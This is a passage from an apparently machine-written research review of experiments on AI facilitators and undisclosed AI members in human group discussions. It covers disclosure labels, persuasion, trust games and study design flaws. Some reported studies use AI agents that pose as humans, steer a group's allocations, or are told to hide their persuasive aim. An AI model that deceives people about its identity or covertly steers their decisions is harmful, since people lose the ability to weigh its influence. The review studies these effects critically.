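The outcome measure may explain part of the difference, since Alsobay and colleagues counted the choice that most members reported, while Córdova and colleagues required a unanimous vote. Scoring the hiring votes by majority would test this. Requiring unanimity in the city task would change little, because all members reported the same decision in 254 of the 281 groups.

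The hiring task was also easier because the group did not start with a shared mistake. Each of the three members had facts that favoured a different candidate, so one of them already preferred A. In the city task, all five members began with the same wrong favourite. Participants in the hiring task also knew exactly what to count, and the facilitator's summaries listed each candidate's exceptional ratings, so the group could read the answer from the summary once enough ratings had come up.

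The hiring facilitator also had more information than the city facilitator. It did not know the private ratings, but its instructions listed which member had information about which topic, so it could ask the right person about a candidate's funding. It also argued against early agreement, which the city facilitator was not instructed to do. It ran on GPT-5, a newer model than GPT-4o.

The existing data cannot separate these explanations, because the two experiments differed in all of these ways. Comparing hiring groups that received a counterargument with those that did not wouldn't separate them either, since the facilitator was more likely to send one when a group agreed quickly. A better test would use both facilitators on both tasks and switch off the counterarguments in randomly chosen groups.

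Sharing more facts cannot fully explain the hiring results. Groups with a shared facilitator mentioned an average of 2.3 of the six private ratings for A, compared with 1.7 in groups without a facilitator. Groups with private facilitators mentioned only 1.9, which was not a reliable increase, yet they chose A as often as groups with a shared facilitator. Participants preferred the shared facilitator, and some with private facilitators wished everyone had received the same messages.

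### How a facilitator can steer a group

A facilitator can change what a group decides without changing how much its members agree. Suppose three people are dividing $100 between two charities. Without a facilitator, they discuss several proposals and all agree on giving each charity $50. If a facilitator keeps repeating an early proposal of $70 and $30, they all agree on that instead, which moves $20 from one charity to the other.

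Parisi and colleagues looked for such shifts in their charity studies. In each of three rounds, participants individually divided a budget among three charities, discussed it for five minutes, and divided it again. The groups that agreed most had the greatest influence on how the researchers distributed $7,200 of real donations.

The main comparison comes from the second study, in which each of 225 groups had one round without a facilitator, one with a facilitator that summarised the discussion, and one with a facilitator that looked for problems such as agreement without reasons. The first study compared three companies' models but had no rounds without a facilitator, so it cannot show whether facilitation helped.

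Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement, but there was little room for improvement. In the first round, the median score after discussion was already 91, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 25 is expected by chance. All participants also had the same information about the charities, so a facilitator could not help by drawing out facts that only some of them knew.

The facilitators did seem to affect how much one charity received. The Global Fund for Women's share of a round's budget was 3.8 percentage points lower with the summarising facilitator than with no facilitator, and 5.5 points lower with the other facilitator. If all groups had equal influence on the payout, this would have cost the charity roughly $65 of the $6,281 distributed in that study. The same percentage shift in a city budget would involve much more money.

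This unplanned analysis compared nine charities under two facilitators. The p-values are below 0.001, so the number of comparisons alone is unlikely to explain the shift. However, members of the same group ended up with very similar allocations, so if the statistical test treated members as independent, the result is less certain than the p-values indicate.

Parisi and colleagues suggest that the facilitators restated people's proposals and so gave unusual ones more weight. This is plausible, but repeating unusual proposals would lower a charity's average only if those proposals tended to be low. That could happen by chance or because the model was more likely to repeat low ones. To help test this, researchers could use the transcripts to check whether groups moved towards the proposals the facilitator repeated more than towards similar ones it left out.

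Participants preferred having a facilitator when they compared the three rounds at the end, often because they thought it made the discussion more inclusive. But the three people's messages were no more evenly divided with one. Their ratings of how heard they felt, given right after each round, averaged 4.5 out of 5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either kind. The summarising facilitator wrote about 186 words per discussion, more than the three people combined (128).

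### An AI that argues for the minority

Some AI facilitators openly act as devil's advocates. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025) proposed one that members could privately send a dissenting view, which the AI would then post in its own words. In interviews reported in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior member in a group with such an AI said they felt less isolated because it also disagreed. The AI's effect on decisions was subtle, and another participant thought it wasn't worth the effort if the outcome stayed the same.

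*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested both ideas with 96 people in South Korea. Two of its interview statements are almost the same as two in the 2025 paper, so the studies probably share participants.

Each of the 24 groups had three "seniors" and one "junior". The instructions encouraged the seniors to prefer a safe option and the junior a bold one, for example when choosing a new team leader. The junior also believed that the seniors' evaluation would affect their pay. Every group did one task without AI and another with an AI that posted after every eight messages. The AI gave its own counterarguments in all the groups, and in half of them it also relayed the junior's private messages. Everyone knew it was an AI, but only the junior knew it might be passing on a person's view.

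| Juniors' average rating (1 to 7) | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI also relays the junior's views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall satisfaction | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |

Juniors were more satisfied when the AI made its own arguments, but less satisfied when it also spoke for them. Interviews suggest a reason. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." If seniors ignored the AI's own argument, juniors lost nothing, but if they ignored an argument it made for a junior, the junior felt personally rejected and could not claim the idea. To have the AI speak for them, juniors also had to write to it while following the discussion, then wait for its next turn.

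Groups still chose what the seniors preferred about 80% of the time. This suggests that the AI improved the juniors' experience more than their influence. It does not show that the groups chose badly, because the tasks had no right answer. Only 12 juniors tried each version, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

The AI's counterarguments did not reliably make juniors feel less safe, whereas undisclosed contrarian agents did make people feel less safe in the movie-plot task. Open identification may not explain this difference, because Lee and colleagues had their AI acknowledge the other side and ask gentle questions, while the undisclosed agents could be dismissive.

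### Facilitator or teammate?

*Exploring The Impact Of Proactive Generative AI Agent Roles* (Mukhopadhyay, Salubre and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI facilitator with an AI peer. Six groups of four people at a Honda research institute worked in the same room on puzzles spread across two screens. Each group had 20 minutes for each of three puzzles: one without AI, one with a facilitator called Fiona and one with a peer called Ava. Fiona summarised the discussion, gave time reminders and suggested ways to divide the work. Ava offered an idea about the puzzle every three minutes and answered questions.

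Groups scored higher with Fiona than with Ava. Neither set of scores differed significantly from scores without AI, although with only six groups the study could easily have missed a real difference. People also found the work more demanding with Ava than with Fiona or without AI. Fiona influenced groups mainly at the beginning, when some adopted its suggestions for organising their work. Later, groups often ignored its summaries because these were long, repetitive or badly timed.

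Participants rated Ava higher than Fiona for improving the team's coordination, even though their groups scored worse with Ava. As in the charity studies, people's impressions were a poor measure of which AI had helped them.

The result is evidence mainly about a peer with unreliable ideas, rather than peers in general. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues chose puzzles that the models available to them could not solve. Only about half of Ava's ideas connected the right parts of a puzzle, and the group lost time following the others. A stronger model that gave mostly correct hints might well have raised scores, but the group would have needed to do less of the problem-solving itself.

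## Does telling people that an AI is present change its effect?

Telling people which member is an AI often changes how they treat it, but seems to have much less effect on how persuasive they find its arguments. People offer a labelled AI less money, cooperate with it less and at first tend to avoid it as a partner. When it argues for a policy, the label makes little difference to how much it persuades them. Most of this evidence comes from games and one-to-one chats, because few experiments have compared group discussions with and without disclosure.

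### Identity, label and belief

Whether a group member is an AI, what the others are told about that member, and what they believe are three different things. For example, an organiser could tell Ben that Ana, a person, is an AI, and Ben might not believe it.

*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) separated the effect of a partner's actual identity, human or bot, from the effect of its stated identity by varying the two independently. The 698 participants played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do well if both cooperate, but each can gain by not cooperating. The bots used a learning algorithm, not a language model. The table gives the number of participants in each condition.

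| Actual partner | Described as a human | Described as a bot |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 170 | 180 |
| Bot | 160 | 188 |

Comparing the two rows within a column shows the effect of the partner's behaviour when people have been told the same thing about the partner. Comparing the two columns within a row shows the effect of the description, and the row for actual bots matters most for disclosure. An honest organiser who replaces a person with an AI changes both the behaviour and the description. Comparing the 170 people with the 188 corresponds to this case, so it cannot show which change made the difference.

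People cooperated in 46% of their decisions with bots and 41% with humans. Describing the partner as a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, which cancelled the bots' advantage. This gap was not significant in the first round, but it was by the second and lasted throughout the game. It may have sustained itself, because when people let a bot down, it lowered its expectations and became less likely to aim for mutual cooperation. Another 190 people read beforehand that players do better if they treat the bot like a human, but they behaved much like those who had not.

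An undisclosed AI member doesn't fit neatly into the table, because participants are given no description of it. But Yan and colleagues found that people who aren't told about AI members mostly fail to spot them, so not disclosing an AI probably has much the same effect as describing it as human.

### Choosing partners among people and bots

Hiding which players are bots can stop people from learning whom to trust. *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) showed this in societies of 15 players. In each round, a selector with ten points met two candidates and could ask each a question. The selector then kept the points or invested them in one candidate, who received 30 points and returned the number they had decided on. The trios changed every round, and players could not build individual reputations.

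In the first study, 15 societies had five selectors and ten human candidates. In 15 others, bots running on GPT-4o replaced five of the candidates, and nobody told the players. The bots gave back 19.1 points on average, compared with 11.4 for the people in the same societies, and wrote messages about two and a half times as long. Yet selectors who invested chose a human 53% of the time, not significantly different from chance.

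Selectors missed the best available option in 43% of rounds in the mixed societies and 32% in the all-human ones. Part of this difference may come from how a miss is defined. If both candidates would return the same amount, choosing either counts as right, and two people may tie more often than a person and a bot.

The selectors' estimates help explain their choices. They expected bots to return 13.7 points, far fewer than the bots did. They judged people fairly accurately in the first round, but by the last round they expected 13.7 points from people, who returned only 9.7. Jiang and colleagues conclude that selectors credited humans with the bots' generosity. But most of the error arose because selectors did not notice that people were returning less. Between the first and last rounds, their estimates for people rose by 1.9 points, while people's actual returns fell by 3.1.

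In the second study, all 300 participants were told that some candidates might be bots. In half of the 30 societies, icons also showed which candidates were bots. Without icons, selectors again chose humans and bots equally often. With icons, they chose a human 59% of the time in the first two rounds but only 42% of the time in the last five. Their payoffs averaged 2.7 points below the best possible, compared with 3.9 without icons. By the last round, selectors who saw icons expected 18.2 points from a bot and 13.4 from a person. They still slightly underestimated the bots, and the icons did not significantly reduce their overestimates of people.

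The early avoidance of bots and the later preference for them are each based on 15 societies and have a p-value of 0.038, so the size of both effects is uncertain. A later paper by the same team, *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (2025), reports the same pattern across three experiments with 975 people, though these probably include the original 675.

The icons helped because selectors could apply what they had learned about one bot to the next. In a committee that meets every week, members can learn how reliable each colleague is whether or not they know which ones are AIs, so a label would probably add less. The bots also deserved the trust they gained. If they had been selfish, the selectors would have benefited from their initial caution.

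Knowing *which* players are bots seems to matter. Selectors who knew only that some players might be bots behaved much like those in the first study, who did not know about the bots. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, where 2,905 people played five two-player games and ChatGPT made some players' decisions. Participants trusted their partner 74% of the time when a person was deciding and 62% when ChatGPT was. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation fell from 56% to 49%. But participants who knew only that their partner *might* have left the decision to ChatGPT treated the partner much like a human, even though they expected people to use this option.

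The size of the drop is less certain. In the open conditions, each participant stated one choice for a human partner and one for ChatGPT, which may have prompted them to make the two different. People also do not always trust machines less than humans. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025), a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in trust between artificial and human partners.

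### Labels in a group discussion

Most discussion experiments vary the AI but not what people know about it. In *AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026), 221 students took part in online threads over four days. The share of students who got no reply fell from 63% without AI to 27% with generic agents and 21% with agents that had individual personas. The experiment did not compare disclosed agents with undisclosed ones.

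Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) did vary the label, in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*. Groups of four or five people in the UK discussed for ten minutes whether doctors and hospitals should use AI. After two, five and eight minutes, a bot called Alex compared the chat with a list of arguments collected from 66 experts, picked one that nobody had mentioned and asked whether the group had considered it. In the second of two experiments, with 2,611 people, the name next to Alex's messages differed between groups. The table shows how many of the listed arguments people made, excluding the bot's messages.

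| Name shown | Change in arguments per person (standard deviations) | Different arguments per group |
|---|---|---|
| No bot | – | 15.4 |
| Alex | −0.01 | 16.2 |
| Alex (AI Participant) | +0.06 | 16.4 |
| Alex (Moderator) | +0.23 | 17.4 |
| Alex (AI Moderator) | +0.15 | 16.6 |

The bot significantly increased the number of arguments per person when it acted as a moderator, whether or not it was labelled as AI, but not when it acted as a participant. The label made no significant difference in either role. Vuk and colleagues conclude that organisers can disclose a bot moderator without losing its benefit.

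The evidence is less conclusive for the moderator. Its estimated benefit was about a third smaller with the AI label, but the reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval for the label's effect of roughly −0.20 to +0.04 standard deviations, so the label could have removed most of the benefit or none of it. Groups that didn't see the label may also have suspected that Alex was an AI, since every message from Alex began with "Have you considered".

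The AI label did not cause the bot's main drawback either. When the bot moderated, people felt that the discussion represented their own and others' views less well, by 0.19 standard deviations with the label and 0.18 without it.

### When people can single out the AI

Being labelled an AI can leave a member worse off when a group divides something. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) studied 2,234 people who bargained in groups of three over 12 points, worth up to about £3. Any two members could agree on a split and leave out the third. The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", but all the players were people, and none of them knew their own label. Any difference between players labelled "Human" and players labelled "AI" must therefore come from how others treated them.

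In groups that included both players labelled AI and players labelled human, those labelled AI earned £0.73 per round and those labelled human earned £0.88, a gap of about 18%. Players facing one opponent with each label opened by offering about 3.3 points to the "human" and about 2.5 to the "AI". Players labelled AI were also slightly less likely to be part of the final agreement (84% of rounds compared with 88%), but most of the gap came from their receiving less when they were included. The gap was nearly twice as large when one "AI" faced two "humans" as when two "AIs" faced one "human".

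The gap did not shrink noticeably over ten rounds. It was also about the same when the instructions said the AI was acting for a person, who would presumably bear the loss. A human member whom the others mistake for an AI during a negotiation might also get a worse deal.

Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) found no such penalty in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*. Their 236 participants played in groups of three people and a simple bot, with the bot labelled either human or AI. In each round, members could put up to 100 tokens into a common pot, which grew by half and was then split equally. The researchers estimate that the label changed contributions by less than five tokens. This margin may be too narrow, because their calculation of the study's precision treats people from the same group as independent.

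In the bargaining game, players can offer an AI less than they offer a person. In the pot game, they can't single out the bot, because they see only the group's total contribution and holding back tokens hurts the other people just as much. Discussion probably falls in between, since members can leave an AI's message unanswered but can still be influenced by a good argument in it.

### Does disclosure protect a group?

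The argument for disclosure is that people need to know which contributions come from an AI in order to weigh them properly. The partner-choice experiment supports this most directly, since labels helped people learn which kind of partner to trust. Disclosure may also reduce social pressure, since people in the moral-dilemma experiment felt little need to agree in public with a voice presented as an AI. And if people know that several members are copies of one model, they can discount agreement among them.

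One objection to disclosure is that people will also discard good contributions. *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) tested the effects of a message's source and its label separately, sometimes giving recipients false information about who had written it (Labroots, 2024). AI-written messages made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but believing that a message came from an AI made them feel less heard. A comparison of correctly labelled messages could therefore show little difference between AI and human writing, even though the AI label makes people feel less heard. Chen and colleagues also found people less willing to adopt a description they attributed to an AI.

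Disclosure can also reduce the benefits of bots in larger groups. According to the 2024 review *A new sociology of humans and machines*, a few undercover bots that always cooperate can increase cooperation in a network, while groups with identifiable bots do no better than all-human groups. However, these results come from separate experiments, and undercover bots have sometimes failed to increase cooperation too.

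Another objection is that labels do not protect people, because AI can influence them even when they know it is there. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), messages about policies shifted opinions by 9.7 percentage points on average. Whether the label named an AI or a human author made no significant difference, although 94.6% of the people who saw one of these labels believed it. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) report in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* that a model's arguments reduce these beliefs even when people think it is human. People can also feel social pressure from openly artificial agents, and those who talked with five such agents felt more of it than those who talked with one.

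Two other experiments that found no effect are less relevant to undisclosed AI members. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 people in the UK chatted with a bot that argued for a policy. Support rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent AI label. But at least 98% of participants in every condition knew they were talking to an AI, so they learned almost nothing from the label. This was probably also true in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), where the banner "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect on people seeking advice about a personal conflict.

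Disclosing an AI's purpose can reduce its influence more than disclosing its presence alone. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also showed some people the bot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. Support then rose by only 6.3 points, about half as much. Ibrahim and colleagues tested a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong. The banner lowered trust but did not significantly change how right people thought they were. Still, the contrast between trust and influence is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. A stronger warning lowered the chatbot's perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and people's belief that they were right by 0.09, though only the first change was statistically significant.

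This suggests that telling a group "Stuart is an AI, and we have told it to disagree with you" would be more useful than telling them only "Stuart is an AI". Nobody seems to have tested such a notice in a live discussion. A good test would have the AI member give sound arguments in some groups and misleading ones in others, and vary the notice independently. Disclosure protects a group if it leads people to reject more misleading arguments but not more sound ones. Vuk and colleagues' bot drew only on the experts' list, so their experiment cannot show whether a label has this effect.

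## What makes results from mixed groups hard to interpret?

An AI member usually changes several things about a group at once, so an experiment can show that mixed groups differ from all-human groups without showing why. Because group members influence one another, a few dozen groups also provide less evidence than the number of participants suggests. Better control groups and larger samples would solve many of these problems, but replacing the participants with language models would not.

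### One more machine, one fewer person

A group of two people and an AI differs from a group of three people in two ways, because it includes an AI and has one fewer person. In the mountain-rescue experiment, students in mixed teams rated their sense of belonging at 4.58, compared with 5.27 in all-human teams. If the researchers had also studied pairs of students without an AI, and those pairs had scored 4.70, the missing person would account for 0.57 of the 0.69-point gap and the AI for 0.12. If the pairs had scored 5.20, the AI would account for 0.62.

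Pairs are an imperfect control because two people talk differently from three. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025), a study of the self-driving car dilemma, used groups of three partly for this reason. One person and one AI can slip into just asking and answering questions, whereas in a group of three, two members can side against the third. The study did not use groups of four because the conversation may split up and some members may leave the work to others.

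Researchers who accept groups of four can make three useful comparisons:

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Three people and an AI, against three people | Adding an AI to an existing group |
| Three people and an AI, against four people | Adding an AI instead of another person |
| Four people, against three people | Adding another person |

If a fourth person helps as much as an AI does, the benefit may come from having another member. The first row matters most to a team that wants to invite an AI to its meetings, while the second matters most to an employer choosing between an AI and a new employee.

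None of these controls separates the effect of an agent being a machine from the effect of how it behaves. Researchers could separate the two by asking a human confederate to follow the agent's instructions. For example, a confederate could challenge every suggestion and write "whatever", which would show how much of the harm from contrarian agents any rude teammate would cause.

### How many people is a group worth?

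If somebody makes a good joke at the start of a discussion, all the members may relax and later report that they felt safe. Their answers then partly reflect the same event, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how similar members of the same group are compared with members of different groups. For groups of m people, the design effect is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

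Dividing the number of people in a group by the design effect gives the number of independent people who would provide the same information. With 24 people and a ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 23 × 0.2 = 5.6, so the group provides as much information as 24 / 5.6, or about 4.3, independent people. Researchers need more groups rather than larger ones, because at this ρ even an enormous group provides no more information than 1 / 0.2 = 5 independent people.

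The loss is much smaller in groups of three. At the same ρ, the 905 participants in the persona experiment by Yan and colleagues would provide about as much information as 765 independent people. The experiment's statistical models also account for similarity within groups.

In the tangram study, Chen and colleagues compared how much six people in one group and 21 in another agreed with their group's final description. If answers from members of the same group have a correlation (ρ) of 0.2, these samples give as much information as about three and four independent people. The two groups would then have to differ by about 1.5 standard deviations to stand out clearly from chance.

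The number of groups also determines how small an effect a study can find. The rescue experiment had 16 mixed teams and 17 all-human ones. If team averages have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference between the two kinds of team is

√(1/16 + 1/17) = 0.35

By convention, a study can reliably detect an effect if it has an 80% chance of finding it statistically significant. This requires a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors. The rescue experiment's standard error was 0.35 standard deviations, so it could reliably detect only effects of about one standard deviation or larger (2.8 × 0.35 = 0.98).

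The study would miss a true effect of half a standard deviation about 70% of the time. An estimate would have to be at least 0.7 standard deviations to reach significance, so the study could detect this effect only by overestimating it by 40% or more. Significant results from small studies are therefore often exaggerated. Reliably detecting an effect of half a standard deviation takes about 64 teams of each kind.

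Calculating in advance how many groups a study needs helps only if the calculation matches the comparison being made. For their study of arguments in the survival task, Yan and colleagues calculated that they needed 84 groups to detect a medium effect, and they had 92. But 84 is about the number needed to detect a correlation of 0.3 across all the groups. Comparing the 28 all-human groups with the 32 groups that had a supportive agent can reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more.

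### Questions that create suspicion

Asking participants after a discussion whether anyone was an AI can change their answers to later questions. Yan and colleagues probably describe the same experiment in two papers, but they give different accounts of the order of the questions. In the persona paper, they write that participants completed the psychological safety questionnaire before judging who was a machine. In the detection paper, they write that participants rated how human each teammate seemed immediately after the discussion. If that rating came first, some people may have answered the safety questions while already wondering whether a teammate was an AI.

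The task can also lead people to suspect that a group member is an AI. Jin and colleagues explain that the movie plot had to be a science-fiction story about artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine with broad, human-like abilities. Inventing such stories for ten minutes may have made participants more suspicious, although they were not reliably better at detecting AI members than in the other tasks.

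Researchers can avoid these problems by asking about identity last and beginning with an open question, such as whether anything about a teammate seemed unusual. They should also ask people in all-human groups, as Yan and colleagues did, to find out how often participants suspect a machine when there is none.

### Why adjusting for detection can mislead

Researchers often want to know whether an AI member affects people who haven't noticed it. A tempting method is to adjust for detection, which means comparing people who were equally good at spotting the machine. But people form their suspicions during the discussion, so the agent's behaviour may have caused them:

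agent's manner → suspicion → feeling of safety

Suppose 100 people talk with a supportive agent and 100 with a contrarian one. Everyone who suspects the agent is a machine rates their safety at 30, and everyone else rates it at 38. The supportive agent makes 10 people suspicious, and the contrarian agent makes 50 suspicious. The average ratings are 37.2 and 34, so the contrarian agent lowered safety by 3.2 points. Adjusting for suspicion makes this effect disappear, because the agent's manner affected safety only by changing how many people became suspicious.

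Adjusting for suspicion can also make an effect appear where none exists. Suppose wary people, who make up half the sample, rate their safety at 32 and trusting people rate it at 40, whether their agent is supportive or contrarian. Wary people suspect both kinds of agent. Trusting people never suspect the supportive agent, but half of them suspect the contrarian one. Among those who suspect their agent, average safety is 32 with the supportive agent and 34.7 with the contrarian one. The contrarian agent seems to make people feel safer only because some of the people who suspect it are trusting.

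This kind of bias is probably small in Yan and colleagues' comparison of their two personas, because an agent's manner evidently had little consistent effect on whether people detected it. In the self-driving car task, people identified 28.8% of supportive agents and 23.7% of contrarian ones, according to *When Machines Join the Moral Circle*. In the movie-plot task, Jin and colleagues report that people identified 25.5% of supportive agents and 31.6% of contrarian ones.

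The comparison with all-human groups is less reliable, because Yan and colleagues' Balanced Detection Index varies with the number of AI members even when a person's recognition rates stay the same. Someone who recognises 31% of machines and 56% of humans, the average rates in the experiment, would have an expected score of 0.04 in an all-human group, −0.07 with one AI member and −0.13 with two. In an all-human group, the index reflects only how often a person called their teammates human, so it may measure trust more than an ability to detect machines.

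It is safer to vary at random what people learn about their teammates, or to measure people's general suspicion before they meet the agent, when it cannot yet have influenced their answers.

Excluding participants for how they behaved in the discussion can cause a similar bias. Yan and colleagues excluded 67 of their 1,047 participants for writing fewer than five messages, with an average length under 20 characters. If a contrarian agent discourages someone from speaking, this rule may exclude one of the people the agent affected most. Researchers can check for this by reporting exclusions separately for each condition and repeating the analysis with everyone included.

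### Participants who bring their own AI

Participants in online studies may paste in text from a chatbot, and some may be automated agents. A group that researchers believe is all human can therefore contain an AI.

AI-assisted submissions seem to be uncommon on Prolific, where Yan and colleagues found their participants. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with their 712,930 submissions to studies on the platform. ChatGPT had helped with 1.00% of the submissions (95% confidence interval 0.72% to 1.32%). Although 68% of the users had received such help at least once, 5% of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues also cite a 2026 estimate that fully automated agents make up no more than 1% of respondents on most platforms.

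The 1% figure covers only ChatGPT, and about three quarters of the users said they also used another AI service more than once a month. But people who use ChatGPT every week are probably more likely than others to use it in a study.

AI use can be much more common on other platforms. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, asked 250 people about drones and found signs that a language model had helped with the written answers of under 10% of people on Prolific but over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. These figures are less certain than the ChatGPT histories, because the researchers had to infer AI use from behaviour such as pasting. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) reports a survey of 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers online, 44 of whom said they had seen some written by a language model. The others may have received none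 or failed to notice them.

None of these studies measured AI use in live group chats. Stafford and colleagues, whom Xu and Malkin cite, provide the nearest figure. They flagged about 21% of focus-group participants as possible users of a language model, based on similarities between texts.

Even a small share of participants who use AI can affect many groups. If each person independently uses AI with probability p, the probability that a group of m people includes at least one user is 1 − (1 − p)^m.

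| Participants who use AI | Groups of 3 affected | Groups of 24 affected |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 21% |
| 10% | 27% | 92% |
| 21% | 51% | over 99% |
| 80% | 99% | over 99% |

If an affected all-human group behaves just like a group with an AI member, a rate of 21% would reduce the measured difference between mixed and all-human groups of three by about half. A rate of 1% would have a negligible effect on that difference. It could also account for at most about one of the 28 percentage points by which people appeared to mistake humans for machines.

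A ten-minute chat leaves participants little time to consult a chatbot, but they could probably do so more easily during the individual tasks before and after it. A participant could paste in a movie plot written by a chatbot or ask it for the best ranking of the survival items. Using a ranking instead of an essay does not prevent the problem, since just over half of the assisted submissions in the study by Sehgal and colleagues involved choices, ratings or exact answers.

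Requiring a good record on the platform doesn't keep out people who use AI either. For the survival study, Yan and colleagues accepted only people with an approval rate of at least 95%. But researchers approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues examined. Of those submissions, 60 had a payment decision and broke a study's explicit ban on AI, and all 60 were approved. Bot tests also go out of date quickly. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) notes that language models can already pass psychological tests that researchers proposed in 2024 to detect them.

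Recording keystrokes and pasting is more promising, and Xu and Malkin found it fairly reliable. When they asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they detected no use. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk, however, lowered data quality. In group experiments, researchers could also check the supposed humans with the kind of classifier that recognised Yan and colleagues' AI members. They would have to train it on ordinary chatbot text as well, because those AI members wrote in a deliberately casual style.

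### Five papers, perhaps one experiment

Much of the evidence on undisclosed AI members comes from five papers with overlapping authors or the same set-up. All five use the names Kevin, Stuart and Bob and agents that check the chat about every 25 seconds. They also report the same pilot test, in which 15 people rated the agents' humanness at 5.43 on average. Three of the papers each cover one task, and the table compares their participant numbers with those for the same task in the 905-person experiment.

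| Paper on a single task | People in all-human groups | Same task in the large experiment | People in groups with one agent | Same task in the large experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival ranking, Yan and colleagues | 84 | 95 | 128 | 120 |
| Self-driving car, *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* | 93 | 93 | 124 | 122 |
| Movie plot, Jin and colleagues | 90 | 90 | 134 | 119 |

The two exact matches suggest that the papers share participants. But each single-task paper has more people in groups with one agent than the large paper does, so the single-task papers are not simple subsets of it. Different exclusion rules could explain this.

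The descriptions of the participants are harder to reconcile. The self-driving car and movie-plot papers describe all 441 of their participants as university students. In the large experiment, only 61 of the 905 people gave "student" as their employment status. Some students with jobs may have chosen a different category, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Either the laboratory recruited more than one sample, or at least one of the descriptions is wrong.

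The five papers report a total of 2,344 participants, but the evidence may come from little more than 905 people, because some may be counted in more than one paper. Treating the papers as independent would overstate the strength of the evidence. Until the researchers clarify the overlap, it is safest to count the papers as one experiment analysed in several ways. The researchers could show how much the papers overlap by publishing the data with the same anonymous code for each person in every paper.

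### How many agents did an experiment test?

A study with hundreds of people may have tested only one or two agents. In the persona experiment, every supportive agent followed one set of instructions, every contrarian agent followed another, and all ran on GPT-5. Adding more people would make the results for these two agents more precise, but would reveal little about supportive or contrarian agents in general. The same instructions might have a very different effect if the agent ran on another model.

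Models also change faster than researchers can publish. Xu and Malkin note that all the major developers released new models after the study's data was collected but before the analysis was finished. Yan and colleagues collected their data in August and September 2025, and by 2026 Sehgal and colleagues were using GPT-5.6 to classify their chat histories. The effect of a newer model on the results is hard to predict. It might have more information about survival in the cold and imitate casual speech better, but it might also follow an instruction to be rude less closely. Repeating a study with several models would show which findings hold across models.

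Studies are also hard to compare because their agents often differ in persona, reply speed and message length all at once. Choi and colleagues' agent wrote long messages and repeated itself, while Yan and colleagues' agents wrote shorter messages at partly random intervals. Any of these differences could explain why people responded differently.

Researchers can separate the effects of these features by varying each one independently. Two personas, two message lengths and two reply speeds give eight combinations. With 16 groups for each combination, the experiment has 128 groups, and each persona, length and speed is used in 64 of them. Comparing those 64 groups with the other 64 is enough to detect an average effect of half a standard deviation for each feature. Finding out whether one feature changes the effect of another would take more groups.

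### Can simulated groups replace real ones?

Recruiting hundreds of groups is expensive, so researchers have tried using language models to play all the members. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three foreign-policy experiments that Kertzer and colleagues published in 2022, which included 3,213 people in 771 groups. One experiment described the outcomes of a policy against an epidemic as either lives lost or lives saved. Some groups decided as equals, while others advised a leader who decided.

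Zhu and colleagues created one GPT-4o agent for each member and gave it a personality based on survey answers. In five of six comparisons, the treatment changed the simulated groups' decisions in the same direction as the human groups'. When the researchers also took statistical significance into account, four of the six results agreed.

This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. Tossing a coin for each direction would get at least five of six right about 11% of the time. GPT-4o may also have learned about some of these effects from published research. People's tendency to take more risks when a choice is described in terms of losses, for instance, is one of the best-known findings in psychology.

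The simulations did not show which people would respond most strongly. In 108 tests of whether the treatment's effect depended on a personal characteristic, such as age or ideology, the human and simulated results agreed 91 times, always because neither showed a significant difference. Six differences were significant only in the human sample, and 11 only in the simulations.

Adding simulated answers to human data hardly helped either. With a quarter of the human answers to the individual version of the experiments, the average error was 0.086, and adding simulated answers reduced it only to 0.085. When the human sample overrepresented some kinds of people, adding them made the estimates worse on average. Zhu and colleagues recommend using simulations to choose which treatments to test on people.

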